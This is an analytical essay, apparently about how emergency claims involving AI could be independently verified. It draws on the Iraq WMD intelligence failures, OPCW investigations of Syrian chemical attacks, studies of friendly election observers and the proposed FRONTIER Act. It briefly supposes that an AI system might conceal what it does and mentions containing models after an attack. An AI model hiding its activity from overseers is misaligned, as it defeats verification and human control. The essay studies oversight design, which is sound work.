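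The commission noted that repetition in President Bush's daily intelligence briefing could make a claim seem increasingly well confirmed when many articles drew on one source. A table in the October estimate counting the reports from each informant would have exposed the problem, showing about 100 from one informant and one from each of the others. Institutes that confirm an AI emergency claim could publish a similar table listing the original logs, witnesses and tools behind each finding.

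### Doubts that did not reach Colin Powell

Some intelligence officers had good reasons to distrust Curveball well before the war. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the mobile trailers took. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator. The CIA also had reports that the Germans found him out of control, but it did not share them with analysts at other agencies, so those agencies endorsed the October estimate without knowing how troublesome its main informant was.

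That autumn, the head of the CIA division responsible for relations with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives. According to the division chief, the representative called Curveball crazy and said he might be a fabricator, but warned that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. A government that asked the Germans for a formal opinion would have received a more confident answer than they gave in private.

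The argument inside the CIA peaked at a meeting on 19 December 2002. A senior officer from the same division said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the leading expert on the case, and his summary the next day played down the doubts. In effect, he had let the analyst decide whether a challenge to the analyst's own judgement was sound.

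Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director about the speech and had mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, the night before Powell gave it. The deputy director did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission could not fully reconcile these accounts. It found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

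After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had begun the secret programme. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was outside Iraq at the time. CIA officers first questioned him directly in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May.

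### The dispute over aluminium tubes

The agencies argued more openly about Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2001 they discovered that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

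The Energy Department had the better case. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors about rockets that used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The tubes were also a poor choice for centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run that many.

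The CIA took confidence from the seemingly independent judgment of the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the rocket that Iraq already had. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

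When the agencies met to agree on the October estimate, those responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the DIA on the tubes. That made four agencies against two, although the two included the department that knew most about centrifuges. The estimate recorded the dissent, so a careful reader could have seen that the experts were divided.

The Energy Department then weakened its own position by agreeing with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Its analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise, but he denied that anyone had applied political pressure.

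The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any of the assessments. This suggests that analysts were not ordered to change their conclusions, but the analyst's remark suggests that experts may still avoid an answer they expect to be unwelcome. President Bush had appointed the commission and had not asked it to examine how his officials used the intelligence.

More evidence from Iraq could not easily have changed the CIA analysts' minds. They treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and so as a further sign of a nuclear programme. Iraq had successfully deceived them before 1991, so their suspicion was sensible, but it left them with no way to find out that they were wrong.

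### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after nearly four years away. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. Both could visit sites that the intelligence agencies had seen only in overhead images.

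According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council on 14 February that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. He added that the items Iraq could not account for might not exist, although Iraq still had to provide the evidence. Powell had claimed that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections, and Blix said the evidence for this could have another explanation.

On 7 March, Blix (2003) returned to the mobile laboratories in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. His inspectors had found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had found no evidence of banned activity, but he could not yet rule it out. His team had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on its terms. He thought the main remaining questions would take months to settle, rather than weeks or years.

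ElBaradei gave the Council a firmer answer the same day. His statement, published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, reported that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had handed over rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and inspectors had interviewed the staff involved. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges.

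The IAEA also examined papers describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and recognised them as forgeries almost as soon as it compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. The WMD Commission lists some of the forger's mistakes, including a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Italian journalist had given copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA had not examined them properly before President Bush said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

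### Why the invasion went ahead

The inspectors' reports failed to stop the war partly because governments disagreed about what an inconclusive finding meant. Blix had reported finding no weapons, which did not establish that Iraq had none. Security Council resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, required Iraq to cooperate immediately and without conditions. Washington treated the unanswered questions as proof that Iraq had failed to comply, while France, Germany and Russia treated them as a reason to keep inspecting.

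The intelligence agencies also failed to reconsider their conclusions. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or programmes. When inspectors found nothing, the committee attributed this to Iraqi concealment. The inquiry concluded that Blix's report of 7 March should have led to a review, but none took place.

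In NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), broadcast on 16 March, Cheney said that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". He argued that the IAEA had a history of underestimating Iraq, and it did miss much of the country's nuclear programme before 1991. But Cheney continued to trust the CIA, even though American intelligence had missed it too. In November 1990 the American agencies thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and they were surprised after the Gulf War by how close it had come.

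Cheney also said that even if Saddam Hussein gave up everything, he would start again once the world looked away. The only acceptable outcome Cheney could think of was for Hussein to disarm and leave the country. Even a perfect inspection could not have met that condition, because by this stage the argument was about whether Hussein could remain in power.

The military timetable left little time for further checks. In January ElBaradei asked for a few more months, which he called a "valuable investment in peace", as UN News (2003) reported. But at the end of that month the British prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted an American timetable for action by mid-March. Supporters of the deadline could argue that Iraq cooperated only because there were troops near its borders, and that the troops could not wait there indefinitely. Blix thought that outside pressure might explain why his teams had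 such good access. This is a fair argument against open-ended inspections, but a weaker one against the few months ElBaradei requested.

No rule obliged the United States to wait for the inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry, most members of the Security Council were not persuaded that inspections had been exhausted. The United States and Britain stopped seeking a new resolution and acted without one. UN staff left Iraq on 18 March, and the war began the next day (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

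A legislature could give a verifier of AI emergency claims more power than Blix had by withholding certain powers from the government until the verifier has reported, and by stating in advance what happens if the report is inconclusive. Otherwise, a government might take a failure to find evidence as a sign that the evidence is well hidden, particularly if it suspects an AI system of concealing what it does.

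### Who could assign blame in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations, and it reached Ghouta within days. In September it reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Its mandate allowed it to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

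The UN team published the angles at which some rockets had landed but could not give its own judgement on responsibility, so outsiders used its data to reach theirs. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, drew lines back from two impact sites and found that they crossed at a Syrian army base. This was one of the best-known arguments against the government, but also one of the weakest. Critics objected that one of the rocket types could not have flown that far, and Sellström later called a range of about two kilometres a fair guess. There was other evidence against the government, including the types of rocket.

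In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which could assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. It was run jointly by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. The mechanism found Syrian government forces responsible for several chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State responsible for mustard gas attacks. Because it had found against both sides of the war, it was harder to dismiss as biased toward either.

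Russia, the Syrian government's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before they blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mandate expired. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on evidence that had passed through rebel hands. Those were real weaknesses, but the vetoes did nothing to correct them, and the first came before Russia could have read the final report.

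Russia could use its veto to stop the Joint Investigative Mechanism from making more findings, so it did not need to influence them. No country has a veto in the UN Human Rights Council, which had its own commission of inquiry. In September, weeks before the Mechanism did, that commission had blamed the Syrian air force for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Separate bodies are therefore useful even when they agree, as long as no single government can close them all.

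In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, which have no vetoes either, voted to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later. The older fact-finding mission would continue to establish whether an attack had taken place.

| Body | Period | Could it assign blame? | Who controlled its mandate |
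|---|---|---|---|
| UN team under Sellström | 2013 | No | UN secretary-general |
| OPCW fact-finding mission | From 2014 | No | OPCW |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015 to 2017 | Yes | Security Council, where Russia had a veto |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | From 2019 | Yes | OPCW member states, by vote |

### Douma: missiles before inspectors

On 7 April 2018 the Syrian army was close to retaking Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area. Videos from that night showed dozens of bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. Rescue workers and opposition groups said a government helicopter had dropped the cylinder. Syria and Russia said rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene.

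According to a version of the OPCW's interim report that Bellingcat (2020) posted online, Syria asked for inspectors and Russia promised to help them. An advance team set out on 12 April. Two days later, before the inspectors had begun work in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

The three governments relied on their own assessments, which drew on videos, witnesses and secret intelligence. The White House said the information pointed to chlorine, and some of it also pointed to sarin. The inspectors later found no trace of a nerve agent in their samples. On the evidence now available, the American assessment was right about chlorine and probably wrong about sarin.

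The governments had reasons to act quickly. They wanted to deter another attack, Russia had vetoed an American proposal for a new investigative body on 10 April, and Syria would control what inspectors saw. But an early attack also puts pressure on the verifier. The strikes gave three influential members of the OPCW a strong interest in its finding, since a verdict that no chemical attack had taken place would have made them look reckless. Syria and Russia had just as strong an interest in getting that verdict.

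The inspectors did not enter the first building until 21 April, two weeks after the deaths, partly because gunmen had fired on a UN security team scouting the route. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town. The inspectors collected samples from both buildings where people had reported cylinders, but they never examined the bodies.

The fact-finding mission published its final report in March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon, and judged that the two cylinders were possibly the source. The mission could not assign blame, but the question of who was responsible depended heavily on whether the cylinders had fallen from the air, because the rebels had no aircraft.

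### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks released more internal documents. In a June 2018 email, a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that an edited draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. Notes of a meeting with toxicologists recorded their view that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine poisoning.

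These were serious objections from people with relevant expertise. In January 2020, Russia held an informal meeting of Security Council members, at which Henderson spoke by video. Russian diplomats presented the leaks as proof that rebels had staged the attack. Henderson had made a narrower claim about how the cylinders arrived, although that claim would be hard to reconcile with a helicopter attack.

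The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. He said that the two men were not whistle-blowers, but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson was not a member of the fact-finding mission and played only a minor supporting role. Whelan was a member but did not go to Douma, and he left the organisation before it did most of its analysis. Henderson disputed the account of his role.

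It was fair to point out that both men had missed later evidence, but the reply dealt more with their standing than with their calculations. Readers could not compare Henderson's engineering analysis with that of the experts whose work the OPCW preferred, and publishing the two side by side would have been a better answer.

The OPCW also had no equivalent of the air-crash rule that lets a participating state attach its dissent to the final report. An inspector who disagreed had to either accept the decision or break confidentiality. When the documents leaked, readers learned of the dissent from academics, activists and governments that had already taken sides. A body investigating AI emergency claims could avoid this by letting its staff publish a short technical dissent, after removing genuine secrets.

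### Investigators working from videos

Civil-society investigators produced the fastest detailed accounts of Douma. Bellingcat, a group that works mainly from public videos, photographs and satellite images, published a survey of the evidence within four days. The group matched landmarks in the videos to satellite images to confirm the filming locations. It also cited volunteer aircraft-spotters who had reported two transport helicopters flying from Dumayr air base towards Douma about half an hour before the attack.

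In June 2018 the New York Times and Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a three-dimensional model of the apartment building. They argued that the dents and grid-shaped marks on the cylinder were consistent with a fall onto the roof. Some of their footage came from Russian television crews, which made it harder for Russia to dismiss the evidence as rebel propaganda.

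These investigators needed nobody's permission, and anyone could retrace much of their work. But they could not take chemical samples, and a video cannot show what happened before filming began. They were also open to complaints about bias. Bellingcat's critics often point out that it has received money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds. That funding is a reason to check Bellingcat's work, which the published videos make fairly easy to do.

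### The attribution of 2023

In its January 2023 report on Douma, the OPCW's attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, flying from Dumayr under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). One burst on the roof of an apartment building and released chlorine that killed 43 people, all of whom the team could name. The other only partly ruptured and mildly affected people who came to the scene.

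The helicopter and air base match those Bellingcat reported in April 2018. The match supports both accounts, though less strongly if the OPCW's investigators also relied on the aircraft-spotters.

The team did much to answer the earlier dissent. It hired a toxicologist and two trajectory experts who had never worked on the case, and sent questions to the two chemical laboratories that the fact-finding mission had used and to a third. Experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions dropped cylinders to see how they behaved. Two groups independently modelled how the gas spread. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples.

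The OPCW team also tested the claim that rebels had staged the attack. To stage it, they might have carried in bodies from elsewhere, placed cylinders beside existing holes or spread bleach to imitate chlorine. The team asked Syria and Russia for concrete evidence. Syria did not answer the team's December 2021 request. Russia supplied no evidence and replied that the OPCW had exceeded its powers by creating the team.

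The greatest weakness was that Syria controlled key evidence. It refused to let the team visit Douma, and it had kept the two cylinders. In May 2018 it told the OPCW that it was storing them safely for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed them. The new experts had to work from photographs, measurements and the samples that the fact-finding mission had taken in 2018. The OPCW had also chosen all the experts, so anyone who distrusted the organisation could distrust them too.

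Even so, the case for a helicopter attack is much stronger than the case for staging. Syria controlled the buildings for years, had the cylinders for more than three years, and would have gained a great deal by proving a hoax, but it never shared the results of its own investigation.

The finding came almost five years after the missile strikes. Arias presented it to the Security Council in February 2023, as UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reported. The team is not a court and uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, so its finding punished nobody by itself. But the OPCW must pass its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria, which gives prosecutors material to start from.

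### What access since December 2024 has added

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began inspecting suspected chemical-weapons sites in March. Their main aim was to find and secure whatever remained of Assad's arsenal.

The clearest gain in evidence about Douma has been testimony. In January 2025, two doctors and a nurse who had treated casualties there told AFP that Assad's security officials had pressed them to tell OPCW investigators there had been no chemical attack. The attribution team had reported in 2023 that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats, but it could not name them. The new accounts also cast doubt on the statements of people from Douma whom Russia brought to The Hague in April 2018 to say that no chemical attack had taken place.

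Witnesses' accounts still call for some caution, because people who once had reason to fear Assad's officials now live under a government that his enemies formed. Physical evidence would be better, but nobody can recover the cylinders, and the buildings have been exposed to weather and visitors for years. Investigators would learn most from the helicopter crews and from the air force's flight logs and orders for 7 April 2018, if anyone kept them.

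## Election observers who contradict each other

A government that holds an election can arrange in advance for observers to disagree, whereas Russia could exploit the inspectors' dissent over Douma only after somebody leaked it. According to the ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online guide for people who run elections, foreign observers need an official invitation, usually from the host's election authority or foreign ministry. A government that expects criticism from one mission can therefore also invite a friendly verifier, a body it chooses because it expects approval.

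Three international missions observed Kazakhstan's parliamentary election in 2004. The Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reported serious irregularities. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, found only minor shortcomings that had not affected the result. Daxecker and Schneider recount in *Election Monitoring* that Kazakhstan's election commission published on its website a long endorsement by the head of the CIS delegation, alongside the more favorable passages from the other two missions. The commission left out their harsher passages. The result stood, and no mass protests followed.

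In Peru in 2000, by contrast, all three missions condemned the presidential election. Widespread protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori eventually resigned and fled to Japan. A bribery scandal also helped bring him down, so the observers' agreement does not fully explain his fall.

### Who invites a mixed group

Inviting an extra, lenient observer is risky for a government, because voters may guess its motive. Daxecker and Schneider expected only governments with a lot to fear from an honest report to take that risk. They tested this on 1,638 election rounds between 1980 and 2004, of which 388 had international observers. They classed an observer organisation as high-quality if it had been willing to criticise fraudulent elections. Four organisations did not qualify, including the CIS and the Southern African Development Community (SADC), neither of which had ever criticised a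 problematic election.

Sixty-two election rounds had both high- and low-quality observers. A fraudulent previous election raised the chance of such a mixture by about six percentage points, a large increase given that only about 4% of all rounds had one. Governments that received more foreign aid were also more likely to host a mixture, perhaps because keeping out all critical observers was too risky for them.

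The evidence that the tactic works is weaker. After fraudulent elections, protests were significantly more likely if two or more high-quality missions had attended, but not if the missions were mixed. Daxecker and Schneider think this suggests that mixed groups spare a cheating government some of the usual punishment, though they concede that the support is weaker than they expected. It may be even weaker than they concede, because their estimate for mixed groups also points towards more protest after fraud and is too imprecise to distinguish from the estimate for two high-quality missions.

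### The growth of friendly missions

Friendly observers have become much more common since the period those data cover. In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) identified 141 organisations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. Many were "zombie" monitors, their term for groups neither willing nor able to report fraud. Their data cover 1,067 elections, observed or not, and exclude long-established rich democracies. Zombie monitors attended about 23% of these elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly steady.

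The growth in low-quality observer missions began after popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, where crowds had protested against elections that Western observers condemned. Russia responded by promoting its own observers. In Sunn Bush and colleagues' statistical model, a country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting a low-quality mission, compared with 60% for one that sends Russia a quarter of its exports. Ties to Russia predicted these missions more consistently than a country's level of democracy. Democratic Botswana often hosts them, probably because it belongs to regional organisations that send observers to all their members' elections. A friendly verifier can therefore come out of loyalty between governments, even if the host has no plan to deceive. An ally's AI institute might confirm an emergency claim for the same reason.

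#### How the imitation works

Friendly missions are hard to spot because they copy the critical ones. E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* draws on 16 mission statements and 13 interviews with senior practitioners. It reports that CIS observers say they use the OSCE's methods, but they first ask whether an election complied with national law and only then whether it met international standards. So two missions could watch the same polling station and reach opposite verdicts without either misreporting what it saw.

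The CIS also competes on timing. According to several OSCE interviewees, it usually waits for the OSCE to announce its press conference, then schedules its own an hour earlier. In an AI emergency, the first finding might shape the debate before a slower team had opened the logs. Requiring all verifiers to publish at the same hour would remove the advantage of publishing first.

An OSCE observer described a meeting in the 2000s between a head of state and four election observation missions. Two government-friendly groups praised the election, the CIS said there were shortcomings but that they had not changed the result, and the OSCE listed serious deficiencies. Television crews then came in, and the head of state told them that every group except one was quite satisfied. Counting verdicts, whether informally like this or under a majority decision rule, protects nobody if the government chooses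 who gives them.

#### Election officials as guests

Some governments now recruit foreign election officials as observers, whose job titles make them look neutral. The European Platform for Democratic Elections' *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026) lists 29 current or former officials who took part in politically biased observation between March 2024 and October 2025. After Alexander Lukashenko won a seventh term in Belarus in January 2025 with more than 87% of the vote, the heads of South Africa's and Zimbabwe's electoral commissions praised the process. Four leading Belarusian election observers, including Nobel laureate Ales Bialiatski, were in prison at the time.

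A conference in Moscow in April 2026 led to a permanent association of self-described independent electoral experts. The organisers counted more than 150 participants from 60 countries. The European Platform for Democratic Elections, a network of election monitors, thinks the association may formalise contacts that used to depend on separate invitations. It also warns that an official's title can imply that an institution gave its approval when it did not. A staff member of a respected AI institute could create the same false impression by endorsing an emergency claim in a private capacity.

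### Split verdicts and protest

*Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether disagreement among observers helps governments. It covers 504 elections for national leaders between 1990 and 2012, in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. The main analysis includes only the 328 elections that international observers attended.

The researchers took each mission's verdict from news reports, including translated local broadcasts, because most voters never read a mission's own report. They sorted the verdicts into approval, mixed praise and criticism, and outright disapproval. They counted missions as disagreeing only if at least one approved of the election and at least one disapproved outright. As the outcome, they counted protests, clashes and other confrontations over the election between the third and thirtieth days after the vote.

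For an election with two missions and otherwise average conditions, the model predicts about 12 such events if both missions condemn it, and about two if one condemns it and the other approves. The model controls for experts' ratings of the election's quality and for unrest before the vote. When it compares elections within the same country, the estimated reduction falls from about 90% to about 80%. The reduction also remains after further controls for press censorship and repression.

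However, the number of relevant elections is very small. Averages in the paper's appendix imply that at least one mission disapproved outright in about 32 of the 504 elections, and that missions disagreed in about 14 of those. A few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. The other 18 or so could include elections where a second mission gave a mixed verdict or no second mission came, so they were not necessarily unanimous.

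It is also hard to show that the disagreement caused the calm. A government with the connections to recruit an approving mission may also be better at keeping people off the streets, and observers may split more often over elections that were less blatantly stolen. Morrison and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by matching similar elections, but they matched elections with several missions to elections with one, which does not make elections with split verdicts comparable to those with unanimous ones.

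### Experiments with voters and officials

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who hears about a disagreement. In December 2022, Morrison and colleagues recruited 583 people in Turkey through Facebook advertisements and asked them to imagine a presidential election ten years in the future, in which one candidate wins by 1% of the vote and the loser calls the election fraudulent. Some participants read that the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had both condemned the election, while others read that one had condemned it and the other had approved it.

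On a five-point scale, the split verdict lowered agreement that protests would be right by 0.34 points, and willingness to join them by the same amount. It raised belief that the election was free and fair by 0.23 points, but this result was only weakly significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for chance differences between the groups. Doubt seems to have discouraged people from protesting more than it changed their minds about the election. Only 14% of the participants supported the ruling party, so the results mainly describe its opponents.

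The Turkish experiment also changed two things at once. Participants who read about a split verdict saw one fewer criticism and one more approval, so the missing criticism may have reduced support for protest as much as the friendly observer's approval did.

#### Kenyan citizens and American officials

In *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) held the criticism constant and added a favorable verdict. They asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Participants who read no observer's report rated the election's integrity at 5.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read that the European Union or the African Union had found it neither free nor fair rated it about two points lower.

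Some participants then read that the government had cited approval by the East African Community, a regional organisation with a poor record as an observer. Others read that the president had accused the critical observers of misunderstanding Kenya and relying on biased sources. Neither reply restored overall confidence in the election, because a loss of confidence among the president's opponents largely offset a gain among his strong supporters. The attack on the observers made people slightly more willing to protest.

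The same dispute had a different effect on 205 current and former American officials in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council. Most came from defence, diplomacy or intelligence. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. An attack on the observers restored about 8 points, and the friendly mission's approval had a similar effect, though both estimates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.09). Only about 2% of the officials contacted took part.

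The attack also backfired by making officials less willing to continue American aid to Kenya. The friendly report caused no backlash, and officials who heard about it expressed more uncertainty when they explained their decisions. Özkaraca and Pratt suggest that the officials' distance from Kenyan politics may have left them more open to doubt than Kenyans were. That explanation is plausible and worrying for AI emergencies, because hardly any minister or voter could judge the evidence from experience.

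### When doubt helps a leader

A president accused of fraud has already won the official count, so he stays in office as long as people cannot agree on whether he cheated. But a leader who claims an AI emergency may have to persuade someone else before the claim has any effect. Whether doubt helps the leader therefore depends on what the law allows while the verifiers disagree.

| Situation | Likely result while verdicts conflict | Who gains |
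|---|---|---|
| A president faces claims of election fraud | The official result stands | The president |
| A leader asks parliament for emergency powers | Parliament delays or refuses | Opponents of the powers, including a developer whose model is at risk |
| The law lets a leader act on any one confirmation | The leader acts on the friendly finding | The leader |
| A leader already holds the powers and nobody has proved the danger over | The powers continue | The leader |

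The same leader can move from the second row to the last. To obtain emergency powers, he needs convincing confirmation of the danger, and one critical institute may be enough to stop him. Once he has the powers, he only needs enough disagreement among the verifiers to keep parliament or a court from ending them. A law could reverse this by making the powers lapse after a few days unless the verifiers confirm the danger again. But a developer with a friendly laboratory could then create enough doubt to end the response to a real emergency.

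Even in the case in the second row, a friendly confirmation has some value. In Kenya, it made people who already supported the president more confident. A leader whose party controls parliament may only need to reassure his own side, and one agreeable institute could give his party's members a respectable reason to vote yes.

These experiments also tested reassurance, since the friendly observers said that nothing was wrong. A friendly verifier who backed a false emergency claim would instead be raising an alarm. People may respond differently to a disputed alarm, because ignoring a real danger can seem worse than believing a false alarm. If so, one confirmation might win their consent despite several denials, and the election studies would underestimate how much a friendly verifier helps a leader who wants new powers.

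### Telling credible observers from friendly ones

Accreditation is less helpful than it sounds, because in elections it is usually a permit from the host to enter polling stations, which friendly missions get easily. Observer organisations have therefore tried to set their own standard. In 2005 a group of them, led by the UN and two American organisations, the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, drew up the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation. Signatories agree to examine the whole election, including the campaign and the count, and to publish what they find. The declaration is not binding, and fewer than half of the 54 signatories attend the annual meetings on implementing it.

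Sunn Bush and colleagues used signing the declaration as a rough test of quality, and 107 of their 141 organisations had not signed. But signing does not guarantee good reporting. The SADC Parliamentary Forum signed, yet its early statements on elections often avoid mentioning significant irregularities. The researchers therefore tried a second test. An organisation failed if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages, and 113 did, including 14 signatories.

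The second test is harder to pass with a promise, but a mission can still pass it by publishing a long enough whitewash. After Azerbaijan's 2020 election, the OSCE published a critical report of 42 pages. The CIS published a ten-page report, well above the test's minimum length, that called the election open and free. Competent observers can also fail the test if governments block their reports. The Economic Community of West African States says it writes detailed reports, but its members usually do not let it release them. The American halt on CAISI's publications would count against CAISI in the same way, which is fair if the purpose is to find bodies whose work the public can use.

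Observers with good reputations can still be wrong. The Organization of American States, which researchers generally class as a high-quality observer, alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's 2019 election. Its report helped force President Evo Morales from office, but later analyses questioned whether its claims were reliable. Outsiders need to see a respected verifier's data and methods as much as a friendly one's.

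Despite this, governments still invite friendly missions, and the share of elections these missions observe kept growing after 2005. Voters haven't benefited much either. Research that Morrison and colleagues cite found that few people in the African countries studied knew particular missions by name. In Tunisia, people trusted observers from the Arab League, whose members are mostly authoritarian, more than those from Europe. The declaration and the published reports are mainly useful to journalists, aid donors and other specialists who have time to look up a mission's record.

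The European Platform for Democratic Elections has gone further by listing individual observers in a public database. It judges them on their independence, their methods and their openness about who invited and paid them. It asks some of them for clarification, and it can remove a profile if evidence shows that the person was misquoted. This chance to reply is important because the platform has an interest in discrediting rival observers. The platform also wants the European Parliament to bar members who join biased missions from its official delegations for the rest of the parliamentary term. Such a penalty might deter politicians, but it would come too late to correct the verdict that voters heard.

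A law on AI emergencies could require institutes to qualify beforehand by publishing their methods and past reports. The best evidence of independence would be a finding that displeased an institute's own government. Real emergencies may be too rare to produce many such findings, so governments would have to rely partly on how each institute performed in staged incidents.

The platform also asks whether an observer's conclusions match the amount of work behind them, a test that would be easy to apply to AI. The typical fake observer it describes visits a few polling stations, sees orderly queues and declares the whole election fair. An institute that spent an afternoon with logs selected by a developer could report what those logs contained, but it would have no basis for announcing that there was no emergency.

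## Competing licensed auditors: the FRONTIER Act and the Gujarat experiment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside body, called an independent verification organisation, to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. Each developer could choose a lenient verifier, much as a government can invite a lenient election observer, but only from those the US government had licensed.

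Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by early September. One cosponsor wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill may be competing for time with at least 11 other AI bills, which cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it does not pass before this Congress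 ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How licensing would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license verifiers, write the rules for them and revoke licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan of its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Every "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

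The bill does not specify who pays these verifiers, but presumably the developer would, since it hires them. The bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The developer may pay for that audit, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The section on licensed verifiers has no such clause. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days, which must require verifiers to disclose their funding.

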